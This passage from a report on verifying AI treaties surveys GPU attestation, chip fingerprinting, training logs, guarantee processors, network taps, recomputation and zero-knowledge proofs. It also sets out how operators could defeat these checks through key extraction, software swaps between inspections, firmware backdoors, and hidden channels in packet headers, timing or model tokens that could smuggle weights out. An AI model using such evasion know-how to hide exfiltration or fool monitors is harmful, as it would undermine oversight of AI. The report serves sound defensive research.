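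2. When the chip starts, it accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and the hardware blocks changes to that firmware until the next reset. The chip also records hashes of what it loaded, which engineers call measurements.
3. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The chip puts the nonce and the measurements into a report and signs it. Yesterday's report would contain the wrong number, so the operator can't send it again today.
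4. The verifier checks that the signature leads back to NVIDIA's certificate and that the nonce is the right one. It then compares the measurements with a reference manifest, a list of hashes of software known to be good.

The GPU runs computations for a program on the server's main processor, which has its own protected environment and its own signed report. Intel therefore advises customers to check both processors together. A customer whose check succeeds usually then sends the key that decrypts its AI model and doesn't repeat the check while the program runs.

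Attestation is fast. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 attestations of an Intel processor paired with an H200 GPU. Both ends of the exchange were on one machine, so the figure excludes network delays. A chip that attested once an hour would lose about 0.03% of its time. The protected mode slows the chip more. In 14 tests with a large language model on B300 chips, NVIDIA measured between 1.0% and 7.5% less output per second. The tests covered only running a finished model, so the slowdown in training may be larger or smaller.

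### This chip, this software

If attestation works, the verifier learns that a chip with a particular key responded after the nonce was sent, and that the chip had loaded software with particular hashes. The verifier cannot learn this much from the scheduler's records.

The statement says nothing about any other chip in the building, so the verifier still needs factory counts or inspections to find undeclared ones.

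Attestation also reveals little about what the permitted software was used for. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a protected environment can sign a statement that it ran the code the customer wanted. This satisfies a customer who wrote the code and supplied the data, but a verifier did neither. On a general-purpose machine, the measured software may be an operating system and a numerical library, which can be used for either a protein simulation or a training run. *EnclaveX* also attests the individual application, which would help with a program that does only one thing. But if a program takes its instructions from input files, its hash stays the same whichever files the operator gives it.

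An operator who knows when checks will happen could also pass one, restart the chip with different software to train a model, and then restore the permitted software before the next check. Checks at unpredictable times would make this much harder, because the operator would need the permitted software in place whenever one arrived.

If the check fails, a cloud customer can withhold the decryption key, and the machine can't do the work. The verifier has no such leverage over a government that trains its own model on its own chips, because the government needs nothing from the verifier and can switch the protected mode off. An agreement would have to require every declared chip to answer challenges, and treat an unanswered challenge as unexplained chip-hours. Even then, the protected environment would hide a forbidden program from inspectors as thoroughly as it hides a customer's program from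 the cloud company.

### Four premises and a state operator

The verifier can believe the statement only if:

- nobody can extract the signing key from the chip;
- the reference measurements describe software that does what the verifier thinks it does;
- whoever holds the machine can't defeat the protection physically;
- no party to the agreement controls the vendor.

A cloud customer can reasonably accept all of these, because the cloud company wants to keep its customers and has little to gain from taking its servers apart to spy on a customer. A state that wants to hide a training run has more to gain, and it can hold the machine for years.

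In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that physical access was enough to break these guarantees on current processors. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers could extract the keys that sign attestation statements and use them to undermine NVIDIA's GPU attestation too. The attack defeated both the premise about the key and the premise about physical access. A stolen key is worse for a verifier than a missing one, because the verifier will accept a false statement signed with it.

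Intel and AMD published advisories, but according to SC Media neither company plans to issue mitigations. Both consider such physical attacks outside the scope of these products. NVIDIA, too, mainly promises protection against software attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe protection even from a "super user" with direct access to memory, and newer versions encrypt the link between the processors to protect it from physical attacks. But Nertney and Mandakolathur also include restricted entry and vetted technicians among the things that make a machine trustworthy. In the treaty case, the operator controls entry and vets the technicians.

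The reference measurements raise a different problem. A matching hash shows that the chip loaded the listed software, but that software may have a flaw or a hidden function, and outsiders can't easily check. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieced the design together from scattered and incomplete documents, because only one component, the kernel module, was open source. The researchers had to speculate about parts they couldn't examine by experiment. They also found security weaknesses, which they reported to NVIDIA. A verifier with enough bargaining power could demand the source code and compile it to see whether the hashes match. That would take a lot of work, but this problem is the most fixable of the four.

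Control of the vendor is the hardest problem to fix, because all attestation depends on the vendor's keys. When Intel's attestation service checks only a GPU, it passes the evidence to NVIDIA's service and copies the answer into its own signed report, so Intel adds no independent judgement about the chip. Verification also depends on the root key, where the chain of signatures ends. *EnclaveX* reports that Intel's checking library could not verify a pre-production machine because the machine's statements led back to a different root key from the one built into the library.

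Suppose China wants to check an American centre that uses NVIDIA chips. The US government could order NVIDIA to certify a key that exists only in software, and Chinese inspectors would see a valid signature from a chip that doesn't exist. When the United States checks a Chinese centre that uses the same chips, this worry mostly disappears, but China may suspect that the chips are being used to spy on it. With Chinese-made chips, the two countries' positions are reversed. A vendor's signature can therefore be good evidence for one country, but an agreement between them needs evidence that both can rely on.

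### Recognising a chip by its delays

Identifying a chip by its physical quirks avoids relying on the vendor's key. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) does this with a program that needs no special rights on the machine. A GPU contains many processing units spread across the silicon, and each takes a slightly different time to reach each part of the memory. The program measures these delays in clock cycles and arranges them in a map with one row per unit. It puts hashes of the summary statistics, the settings and its own code into a certificate that anyone can check without a GPU.

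Alpay and Alpay tested five rented GPUs. They ran an RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and took 358 maps of the delays across its 170 units. The delays typically varied by 0.09 of a cycle, or 0.025% of the average, so the map is stable enough to serve as a fingerprint. A classifier that used only the shape of each unit's delays distinguished this chip from an RTX PRO 6000 without error.

The delays also reveal the type of chip. An H200's units form two groups of 66, and reaching memory on the other group's side takes 31 cycles longer. A B200 is made of two joined pieces of silicon, and its units form two groups of 74, with an extra delay of 30 cycles. The older V100 has no such split. A company that billed for a B200 and supplied a V100 would have to fake the B200's delay pattern.

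They check location with the speed of light. If a signal takes time ρ to travel from a known point to the chip and back, the chip can't be farther away than

r = ½ × ρ × ⅔c

where c is the speed of light and ⅔ allows for the slower speed in glass fibre. A round trip of 0.79 milliseconds puts the chip within 79 kilometres. Measurements from 168 points around the world placed the B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations that they tried. An earlier test in Sofia used only 30 points, and it could not rule out Reykjavik. The operator can make a chip seem farther away by adding delay, but it can't make the signal travel faster.

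The two chips in the fingerprint test were different models, with 170 and 188 units, so their fingerprints were bound to differ. An operator trying to deceive an inspector would swap one B200 for another. Alpay and Alpay cite earlier research that distinguished chips of the same model, but they did not test this themselves. They say that their method isn't tamper-proof and that a vendor's attestation is stronger where a chip supports it.

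The larger difficulty for a treaty is that the measuring program runs on the operator's computer. An operator with root access could try to record a chip's map once and return the same numbers later, and the hashes would still match. Even a genuine map identifies the chip but does not show what software it runs. The method would be most useful to an inspector who brings a trusted computer, plugs the chip into it, and checks whether the chip is the one she measured last year.

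### Chips that log their own training

Ordinary attestation covers what a chip loads, so anyone verifying a training run also needs a record of what the chip did afterwards. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an early and detailed scheme for this. The scheme relies on a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. During a large run, each chip holds part of the latest weights in its memory, and these weights depend on everything that has happened in the run so far.

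At random moments, the chip's firmware pauses the work and copies the part of memory that holds the weights to the operator's storage. The timing is random because an operator that knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each copy. The firmware also hashes the copy, and either stores the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to or signs the hash and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. Later, the operator must provide the data and settings that produced the logged weights, and the verifier checks that they are consistent with those weights.

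Attestation confirms that the chip runs the logging firmware. NVIDIA set a commercial precedent by using signed firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its GPUs. But Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that a party with unlimited physical access could undermine both the attestation and the rule that a chip runs only signed firmware. He therefore added inspections of randomly chosen chips, at the data centre or at a neutral site. The inspector checks the serial number, reads the log and looks for signs of tampering.

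To estimate the number of inspections, suppose a forbidden run continues for another 10^25 operations after it crosses the limit, spread over a year. At the full speed of an H100 chip, this keeps about 317 chips busy. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of them will hold at least one after a month. In a machine with 10,000 chips, a randomly chosen chip then has a chance of

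317 / 10,000 × 0.95 ≈ 3%

of holding the evidence, and about 76 inspections give a 90% chance of finding it. The other rows in this table are Shavit's figures for a run of almost the same size:

| Chips the operator owns | Inspections a year for a 90% chance |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 7 |
| 10,000 | about 76 |
| 100,000 | 771 |
| 10 million | 77,200 |

The number of inspections grows with the stock of chips because a run of the same size becomes a smaller share of the total. Shavit also considered a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, where a run would need fewer chips and be harder to find. That would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

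These figures assume that every inspection works. Shavit argues that most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that are almost impossible to hide. An attack that leaves the chip intact would escape this check, and after the 2025 research a verifier shouldn't rule out such an attack. In a footnote, he acknowledges that a chipmaker might help the operator by writing firmware with a secret way to switch off the logging. Inspectors would then find an undamaged chip, the approved firmware and an empty log.

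Shavit could not find a straightforward way for firmware to tell AI training from scientific computing, such as climate modelling, which runs on the same chips. Until someone finds one, he wrote, some chips have to be exempt from logging, and the guarantee covers only the chips that the operator agrees to have monitored.

### A second processor in a sealed case

Later proposals are meant to make tampering harder. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, add a guarantee processor to each AI device. This is a separate security chip that can make verifiable claims about what the AI chip has done and enforce rules on what it may do next. A secure enclosure surrounds the hardware, and the device disables itself if it detects tampering.

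In *Part III* of a series on these devices, Aarne and Petrie (2025) ask how rival states could come to trust them. They don't think today's commercial security features are good enough, because manufacturers hurry new chips to market, test them against weaker opponents than a state, and sell to buyers who can't judge their security. They would prefer an open design that experts from several countries examine, with a reason given for every choice. They mention the suspicion that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards. A reviewer might miss such a weakness in a finished design, but a designer who has to justify each choice to a rival would find it harder to insert one.

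If states can't cooperate even on this, Aarne and Petrie suggest giving each device two guarantee processors, one from each bloc. Both do the same work, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A false statement gets through only if both processors produce it, so each bloc needs to trust only its own processor, much as in Simmons's chain of authentication channels. The part that compares the outputs must also be protected from tampering, so each bloc would build its own enclosure, one inside the other. Doubling the security hardware might raise its cost from 5% to 10% of the device's cost, which Aarne and Petrie consider tolerable.

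The design does give each side a new way to attack the other. A bloc that could make its own processor give a wrong answer on command could shut down the other bloc's AI chips.

Someone must also check that factories build the approved design. Aarne and Petrie want observers from each bloc inside the factories, independent testing of every guarantee processor, and detailed laboratory examination of perhaps one finished device in a thousand. Buyers would receive devices at random, so that nobody could arrange to buy a whole compromised batch. If a cheat slips 1,000 compromised devices into production, the laboratory has a 63% chance of receiving at least one. At the speeds assumed for the example machine, a run of 10^25 operations spread over a year needs about 800 chips. If only those were compromised, the chance would be about 55%. Stealing a finished model may take only one compromised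 device, which random sampling will almost certainly miss.

### Whether rivals can share a chip

Cankaya advises researchers to give trusted chips a much lower priority, mainly because it is extremely hard to show that a chip contains nothing hidden. In one demonstration, researchers altered a chip's behaviour by changing traces of added chemicals in the silicon, without adding circuitry or changing the layout. Such a change would be hard to find even with an electron microscope. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of chip-checking methods in which Ilhan and colleagues (2026) concluded that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. A software update can't remove the flaws they describe once the chip is in use.

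Cankaya also points to nuclear arms control, where researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronic equipment that both sides could trust. By his account, they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in electronics. *If you can't trust then verify*, a simplified account of his proposal, adds that Washington and Moscow never agreed on a shared chip design.

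The United States and Russia still managed to verify treaties. For two decades, American inspectors stood outside a Russian missile factory and X-rayed every container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, Baker (2023) argues from the nuclear record as a whole that, with some preparation, states could reduce the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements to a level they have managed before. The treaty successes are evidence that inspection can work, but they don't show that rivals can share a complicated chip.

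This record is a strong argument against a single chip that everyone must trust. It is a weaker argument against the design with two processors, because neither side has to accept the other's processor. Deterrence also requires only a good enough chance of exposing a hidden flaw, not proof that no chip has one.

The 63% chance assumes that the laboratory recognises sabotage in every compromised device it examines. If it recognises a well-hidden change in only one of every twenty, the chance falls to about 5%. Testing more devices helps if the laboratory's failures are random, but not if none of its instruments can detect the flaw. Neither Cankaya's examples nor Aarne and Petrie's plan gives a figure for how often a laboratory would recognise sabotage. This would be worth measuring, for example by having one team hide changes in a simple security chip and another try to find them.

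Baker and colleagues think that features built into the chip could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method they studied, because these features are closest to the calculation. But they expect states to be able to get round them until research has made substantial progress. Unsolved problems include how to check that a scanned chip matches its published design, and how to find a model in memory when its owner has tried to disguise it.

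Cankaya has the stronger case on timing, because he wants a system that states could install within weeks or months, while a new AI chip takes years to reach data centres. Aarne and Petrie accept that an agreement would also have to deal with existing chips that lack the new hardware. For those chips, a verifier that can't trust the vendor needs equipment outside the chip. Cankaya's alternative also compares the answers of processors that each side supplies for itself, but it connects them to the network cables through glass splitters that both sides can inspect.

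## Network taps and recomputation between parties that distrust each other

An inspector can confirm under a microscope that a glass splitter contains nothing but glass, but nobody can check a modern chip this way, and each side of an AI agreement has reasons to distrust the other's electronics. The verifier can't rely on the operator's records, and the operator won't let a foreign device read its model weights, code or customers' data. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the verifier is a government that wants to steal them.

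Kimpson and colleagues look to methods other than the power meter, such as rerunning the computation, to confirm that declared work took place. But whoever reruns it needs the input data, which the operator wants to protect.

Network taps are one of six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe in their RAND working paper, which draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews:

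| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in AI chips | The chip logs traces of its own activity | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange and compare them with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices give a total that the declared work has to match | Someone has to build separate trusted computers for the analysis |
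| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues argue that a full version of any one layer could verify an agreement by itself, and that the layers are largely independent. The taps and the sensors overlap more than the table suggests, because both need a trusted place to rerun declared work. An operator that could cheat in the recomputation would weaken both layers at once. The three layers that rely on people need little new technology and could start soonest.

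### One request crosses the boundary

In April 2026 Cankaya and colleagues published a design for a tap at the boundary of a data centre, where its internal network meets the outside world. They had in mind centres that serve language models to customers. Suppose a customer asks such a model to summarise a contract:

1. The request arrives encrypted, and a server at the edge of the centre decrypts it.
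2. The request passes through the tap, which lies on the only route to the AI chips. The tap hashes the request and sends the hash to the verifier.
3. The chips write the summary one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word.
4. The answer leaves by the same route, and the tap hashes it too.
5. The operator stores the request and the answer, with a list of which data each hash covers.

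The verifier receives nothing but the hashes.

A single hash can cover more than one answer. Suppose the tap hashes packets in groups of 150, with one token in each packet, and two answers are 120 and 70 tokens long. The first hash then covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier later asks about that hash, the operator has to use its list to identify both requests and produce them. Larger groups leave fewer hashes to store but make each check longer. With one hash a month, a single check would require repeating a month of computation.

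Hashing packets in very small groups is risky for the operator. If each hash covered one token from a vocabulary of 200,000 and the rest of the packet were predictable, the verifier could hash every possible token in advance and use the results to identify the token behind each hash. Hashing about 100 packets together prevents this, because nobody could try all the combinations.

A computer can also hide a message in the header of each packet it sends, which has port numbers and other fields that the computer can choose freely. A computer that picks port 5000 for a 0 and port 5001 for a 1 sends one hidden bit per connection. At 1,000 connections a second, that is about 10 megabytes a day. The verifier can't recompute a free choice, so the design includes an active warden, a device that overwrites these fields with random numbers. The warden also holds packets briefly and releases them on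 a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message.

Whoever chose the random numbers could hide a message in them, so the two sides generate them together. Each side first commits to a string of bits, and then both reveal their strings. The warden compares the strings position by position, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. If the operator committed to 0110 and the verifier to 1100, the result is 1010. Neither side can control the result, because each had to commit before it saw the other's bits.

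### How each side checks the other's device

The verifier has to rely on the processor that computes the hashes, so the verifier supplies it. The operator may then suspect this processor of also sending out pieces of the data. A passive splitter removes most of that suspicion. The simplest kind is made of glass fibres fused together so that light from one fibre continues down two. The operator puts a splitter on the fibre that carries the hashes to the verifier and gets an exact copy of everything sent on it. The operator also has its own copy of the traffic, so it can compute the same hashes, compare them with what the processor sent, and detect even one extra byte.

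The verifier's processor could still hide a message in the timing of its signals or in small changes to the light. The operator therefore adds a device that converts the light into an electrical signal and back into light, and sends the hashes on at fixed times. This removes any message hidden in the original signal. But the operator's device could alter the hashes, so a second splitter, placed after it, returns a copy to the verifier's processor, which compares the copy with what it sent.

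The splitters and a few other optical parts, such as one-way links, are the only components that both sides have to trust. Cankaya suggests making them easy to swap while the system is running. Either side could then pull one out without warning and cut it open in a laboratory.

### A sealed room in the operator's building

The April design only covers collecting the hashes. Cankaya's working paper describes how the verifier checks some of them. The verifier picks hashes at random and sends them through a one-way link into a sealed room in the operator's building. The operator supplies the matching data and the settings it used.

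The room contains at least three small computer clusters. The operator trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. They come from different suppliers and run different software, so that one flaw is unlikely to affect them all. Each cluster receives the same inputs and does the following:

1. It hashes the data and checks that they match the hashes the verifier chose.
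2. It runs the declared model on the request again and compares the result with the recorded answer.
3. It checks whether the work followed the rules, for example whether the model is on a list of permitted models.

A result leaves the room only if the clusters agree. If they find no problem, they can return just the hashes the verifier asked about. The verifier then knows that those items passed, but hasn't seen the contract or the summary.

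Running a large model requires fast AI chips, and the verifier may not have any that it trusts. Cankaya solves this by pairing an untrusted fast machine with a small, simple one that the verifier does trust. The small machine passes on the request but withholds the recorded answer, then compares the two answers itself. A sabotaged fast machine can't fake a match because it has no access to the recorded answer.

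This room is a greater risk to the operator than the tap, because the verifier's machines inside it are programmable and work with unencrypted secrets. Cankaya thinks even a few leaked bits could matter. A hostile cluster could leak one bit by disagreeing with the others, since the verifier would notice that no result came out. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance how many such faults to tolerate before they investigate.

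Nuclear arms control offers a modest precedent. Researchers have built information barriers, which measure a warhead's radiation and show inspectors only whether the reading passes. One of them, CIVET, runs jointly developed software on hardware that both sides can inspect completely. Measuring and checking radiation is much easier than rerunning a large language model.

In Cankaya's scheme, an operator that can't match a hash fails outright, but a recomputed answer that differs from the recorded one leads only to an investigation, because the settings may have been false or the equipment faulty. A disagreement between the clusters also leads only to an investigation.

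### Guarding the building

The hashes are complete only if no data leave by another route. An operator could finish a secret training run, copy the model onto a disk and have a technician carry it out. Cankaya and colleagues' design depends on physical monitoring but does not include it.

According to Cankaya, the guards would have to continuously watch everyone who enters or leaves, every device those people touch inside, the cables to the taps, and the perimeter of the site. Sensors would monitor the servers for suspicious radio and sound signals and send the verifier only an alarm. Inspectors would also examine random samples of the optical parts and check who had made each device. Since the verifier's inspectors might be spies, the operator could insist on teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another.

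A server can be made to leak data secretly without a technician's help, by emitting radio signals or by varying its power use in a pattern that someone can read from the power line outside. Cankaya considers radio and power lines the most serious of the hidden channels. He recommends filters on the power lines and jammers that drown radio signals in noise. He doesn't think anyone can reduce the leakage to zero, but he considers a limit on the order of kilobits a second much more achievable. At one kilobit a second, a one-terabyte model file would take about 250 years to send.

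Existing standards for secure rooms don't fit this purpose well, because their designers wanted almost no leakage and didn't need to protect thousands of racks quickly. For example, manufacturers make the best power filters in small numbers and assemble and test them mostly by hand. How to mass-produce cheap, tamper-evident enclosures is still an open research problem.

The scheme therefore depends on trusting guards instead of chips. That is a reasonable exchange, because states have more experience guarding buildings than proving chips harmless. But to use the scheme, the host must accept a permanent foreign presence around some of its most valuable machines.

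### How much can still get out

Even a perfectly guarded tap has to let the model's answers through, and an operator could hide information in them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies a thief who controls a company's servers and smuggles out the model's weights this way. A state could use the same method to export the results of a secret training run.

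A related proposal, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026), would measure how much unexplained information leaves the computing centre in its outputs. The verifier picks a random output and asks the operator to show that a permitted calculation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. The better the prediction, the less unexplained information the output can carry.

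Information theory gives a simple way to count that room. If the permitted calculation gives a token the probability p, the token's unexplained information is

−log₂(p) bits

A token with a probability of 99% contributes about 0.01 bits, one with a probability of 50% contributes 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in 1,000 contributes about 10 bits. A 20-token answer with 19 tokens at 99% and one at one in 1,000 therefore totals about 10 bits, nearly all from the one unlikely token. Without any check, each token could carry 17.2 bits, because the vocabulary has about 152,000 tokens, and the whole answer could carry 344 bits.

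Cankaya and colleagues estimate from Rinberg and colleagues' results that recomputation leaves about 0.1 bits per token. The table applies this to the example machine with 10,000 chips, assuming each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and the operator controls every answer. The last row shows what a much stricter check would achieve.

| Free information per token | Hidden data rate | Time to send a one-terabyte model |
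| --- | --- | --- |
| 17.2 bits (no check) | 344 megabits a second | 6.5 hours |
| 0.1 bits | 2 megabits a second | 46 days |
| 0.001 bits | 20 kilobits a second | 12.7 years |

Larger centres leak faster, and Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one with 200,000 chips could send the same model in under three days at 0.1 bits per token. They regard this leak as by far the largest weakness left in their design. An operator that instead faked hardware failures, and signalled through the point at which each answer broke off, could send only about a kilobit a day.

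These limits suit an agreement about training better than one about how people use AI. Training produces a large file, which takes a long time to send through a narrow channel, whereas the answer to a forbidden question may fit in a few hundred bits. Cankaya and colleagues accept that stopping every hidden bit is probably futile. The operator could also keep the secret model inside the centre and use it there, but it would have to pass off the model's answers as those of a declared model, and recomputation would reveal the mismatch.

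### Calculations that don't repeat exactly

The 0.1 bits exist because two honest runs of the same model can give slightly different answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and so does adding the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. An AI chip adds millions of numbers, and the order can depend on how many requests it is handling at the time. Occasionally a tiny difference changes which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the two answers diverge from there.

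The verifier has to tolerate some of these differences, and a cheat can imitate them. The 0.1-bit figure is for a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, so 10,000 checks a day on an honest operator would produce about one false alarm.

Cankaya replies that the rounding differences only look random. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software simulating a GPU can reproduce its rounding exactly. The operator has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the model among its chips, the software versions, and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and the operator can record it as one whole number for each pass through the model. The check then either passes or fails, and the operator can't blame a mismatch on rounding.

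The operator also has to fix the random numbers a model uses to choose among likely tokens. If the operator could pick these numbers freely, it could use them as a subliminal channel like the one Simmons found in digital signatures. Choosing them by the joint coin flip would prevent this.

This reply looks strong for running finished models. Cankaya and colleagues also note that in 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that makes results repeatable in one of its large commercial models, supposedly with little loss of speed. But Cankaya's own simulator is a proof of concept, demonstrated on a small model, Qwen3 4B. He hasn't optimised it for speed, though that matters less if the verifier samples rarely.

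### Proofs in place of the sealed room

Cankaya's second plan would replace the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the secret data behind it. The operator could prove that a committed model, run on a committed request, gave a committed answer, and no foreign machine would handle the weights or the request. The taps and guards would still be necessary, because a proof covers only the traffic that the taps recorded.

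The usual objection to these proofs is that they take too much time and computing resources. One early system needed about an hour, 128 processor cores and about a terabyte of memory to prove one run of a model with only 81 million parameters. A later system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The same chip should be able to run the pass itself in about half a second.

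Proofs are more practical if the operator only has to prove a sample of requests. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. With 100 chips set aside for proofs, the operator could prove about 10,800 requests a day, or one in 1.6 million. If none of a day's proofs failed, we could conclude with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips for the same assurance, if the computation per proof keeps growing with the square root of the model's size.

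A share of 0.028% is still almost five million requests a day. But sending a one-terabyte model in falsified answers would take about 230 million of them, even at the full 17.2 bits per token, and the verifier could expect to sample around 140. An operator that accepted an even chance of being caught could send about five gigabytes. The same arithmetic applies to recomputation in the sealed room, where each check takes far fewer resources.

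Zero-knowledge proofs work on whole numbers, while AI chips round fractions, so a proof that reproduces a chip's exact output would have to include a simulation of that rounding. Cankaya calls this an open problem, and the simulation would add to the computation needed. Most current systems hide the weights but require the operator to publish the model's architecture, which many companies treat as a trade secret.

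### Traffic inside the cluster and between sites

A tap at the boundary doesn't record the much larger flow of data between the chips, so a secret job could run inside the cluster without producing any hashes. Cankaya and colleagues accept this limitation. They designed the tap to stop such a job's results from leaving the cluster, and they recommend more taps on the internal network as an extra defence.

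For centres that run finished models, Cankaya suggests drawing the boundary around groups of a few hundred chips. The heaviest traffic then stays inside each group, and the requests and answers that cross the boundary are small enough to record in full. Declared training is harder to check this way. A large run may fill a whole cluster for months, and data goes in at the start and a model comes out at the end, so the verifier would have to repeat the entire run to explain the output.

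To check shorter stretches, the verifier needs intermediate results from the internal network. Recording everything there would be very expensive, so Cankaya proposes copying random samples of the light in the network's optical links. These links carry between 53 and 112 billion signals a second, and the splitter used for copying weakens the light that reaches the receiver. The engineering firm Amodo is investigating whether the links would still work reliably.

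An operator can also divide a training run among several sites. The most prominent method in MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* is DiLoCo, in which each site trains its own copy of the model and the sites exchange updates only occasionally. This causes no special difficulty if every site has a tap, because the hash of an update that leaves one site should match the hash of data that arrive at another, and the operator has to account for both.

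If one of the sites is undeclared, the monitored site has to hide its updates in ordinary answers. At the 2 megabits a second in the table above, sending a one-terabyte update would take 46 days, which is too slow to be useful. But if the operator could compress the update a hundredfold, sending it would take 11 hours, and a training run that exchanged updates once a day might become possible. At 20 kilobits a second, the compressed update would again take 46 days. Exact recomputation therefore matters more against divided training than against the theft of a finished model. The design also places no limit on information hidden in incoming requests, so the undeclared site could send its own updates to the monitored site much more easily.

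*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) proposes a different response, which is to test for a property that training can't have. Roughly, a workload is compartmentalised if it splits into pieces that can each be reproduced separately from a small input with little computing. Answers from a finished model split up naturally in this way. In a frontier training run, each step depends on the weights that all the earlier steps produced, so a single step needs an input of many terabytes. The verifier could test for compartmentalisation without reading the operator's code. The idea is promising because it would also cover training methods not yet invented, but it works only if training continues to need such large inputs.

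### Costs and prototypes

The published cost estimates come mostly from the designers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a centre with 100,000 chips would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes of outgoing data a year. At early 2026 prices, the disks would cost about €22.5 million, which they put at less than 1% of the centre's cost. They deliberately estimated high, assuming one token per packet and no compression. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Neither figure includes guards, enclosures or the sealed room.

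Cankaya hopes to keep the cost of the whole system below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%, but this is a target rather than an estimate. It is unclear how much other traffic, such as software updates and administrators' sessions, crosses the boundary. His cost estimate for the taps assumes that total traffic across the boundary is at most 100 times the traffic from the model's answers.

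The parts of the system are at very different stages:

| Part | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary network taps | In commercial use; the German stock exchange has 60 tapping and timestamping devices in Frankfurt |
| Active warden | Researchers at Rice University built one on a programmable switch; nobody has built one with fixed circuits |
| Complete boundary tap with mutual checking | A simulation in Python, which handled about 39 megabits a second |
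| Exact recomputation | Proof of concept with a small model |
| Sampling of fast internal links | Under investigation |
| Sealed room with three clusters | Design only |

A single fast link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much as the simulation handled. Commercial equipment already processes traffic at that rate, so Cankaya and colleagues don't expect speed to be the obstacle. They think it matters more that specialists try to break the system before anyone relies on it.

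The most prominent plan to use this approach is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. The plan's verification scheme combines taps and recomputation with memory wipes, limits on the connections between racks and, if they become efficient enough, zero-knowledge proofs. The day after publishing the scenario, the project listed further research it wanted on whether the plan is feasible.

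Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, published after July 2026, describes a pilot recomputation system that the firm is building with network taps on a rack of H200 chips. The pilot uses DiFR, a statistical check that allows for small numerical differences, so the recomputation doesn't have to be exact. Amodo is also working on packet hashing, tap design, power analysis and memory wipes. The same page describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods on racks of H100 servers. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures.

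The available account of Amodo's progress on Plan A is second-hand and comes from *Fides*, an open-source software version of the tap. *Fides* reports that, of the 17 pieces of engineering the approach needs, Amodo rated four as active, six as not started, seven as not on track, and memory wipes as uncertain. These ratings add up to 18, so at least one number is wrong, but either way only about a quarter of the work was active. The pilot on the H200 rack, DiFR and Cankaya's simulator all check the answers of finished language models, and none of them has to recognise a climate simulation.

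## Checking a shared scientific supercomputer

Alps, the supercomputer of the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano, runs climate simulations and trains language models. It has 10,752 AI chips, close to the 10,000 in the example machine. Nobody appears to have tested treaty verification on a computer like this, so most judgements about how the methods would work there are based on published specifications and experiments with much smaller equipment.

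### Two public machines

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the machine from the operator's side. Alps has 2,688 nodes, each with four Nvidia GH200 chips. CSCS divides the nodes among platforms for general simulation, climate and weather, and machine learning. Each chip can send 200 gigabits a second into the internal network, according to *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a language model that Swiss researchers trained on Alps.

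Perlmutter, at the US Energy Department's NERSC centre in Berkeley, is similar, with 7,168 older A100 chips and network links of the same speed (Deslippe 2025, *NERSC Overview*). In 2024 the centre had about 11,600 users working on 1,179 projects and stored 460 petabytes of data, according to NERSC's *By the Numbers 2024*.

CSCS awards time in its main research programme, the User Lab, by peer review. CSCS's *Finance & Resources Extract 2025* shows how the programme's users spent that time:

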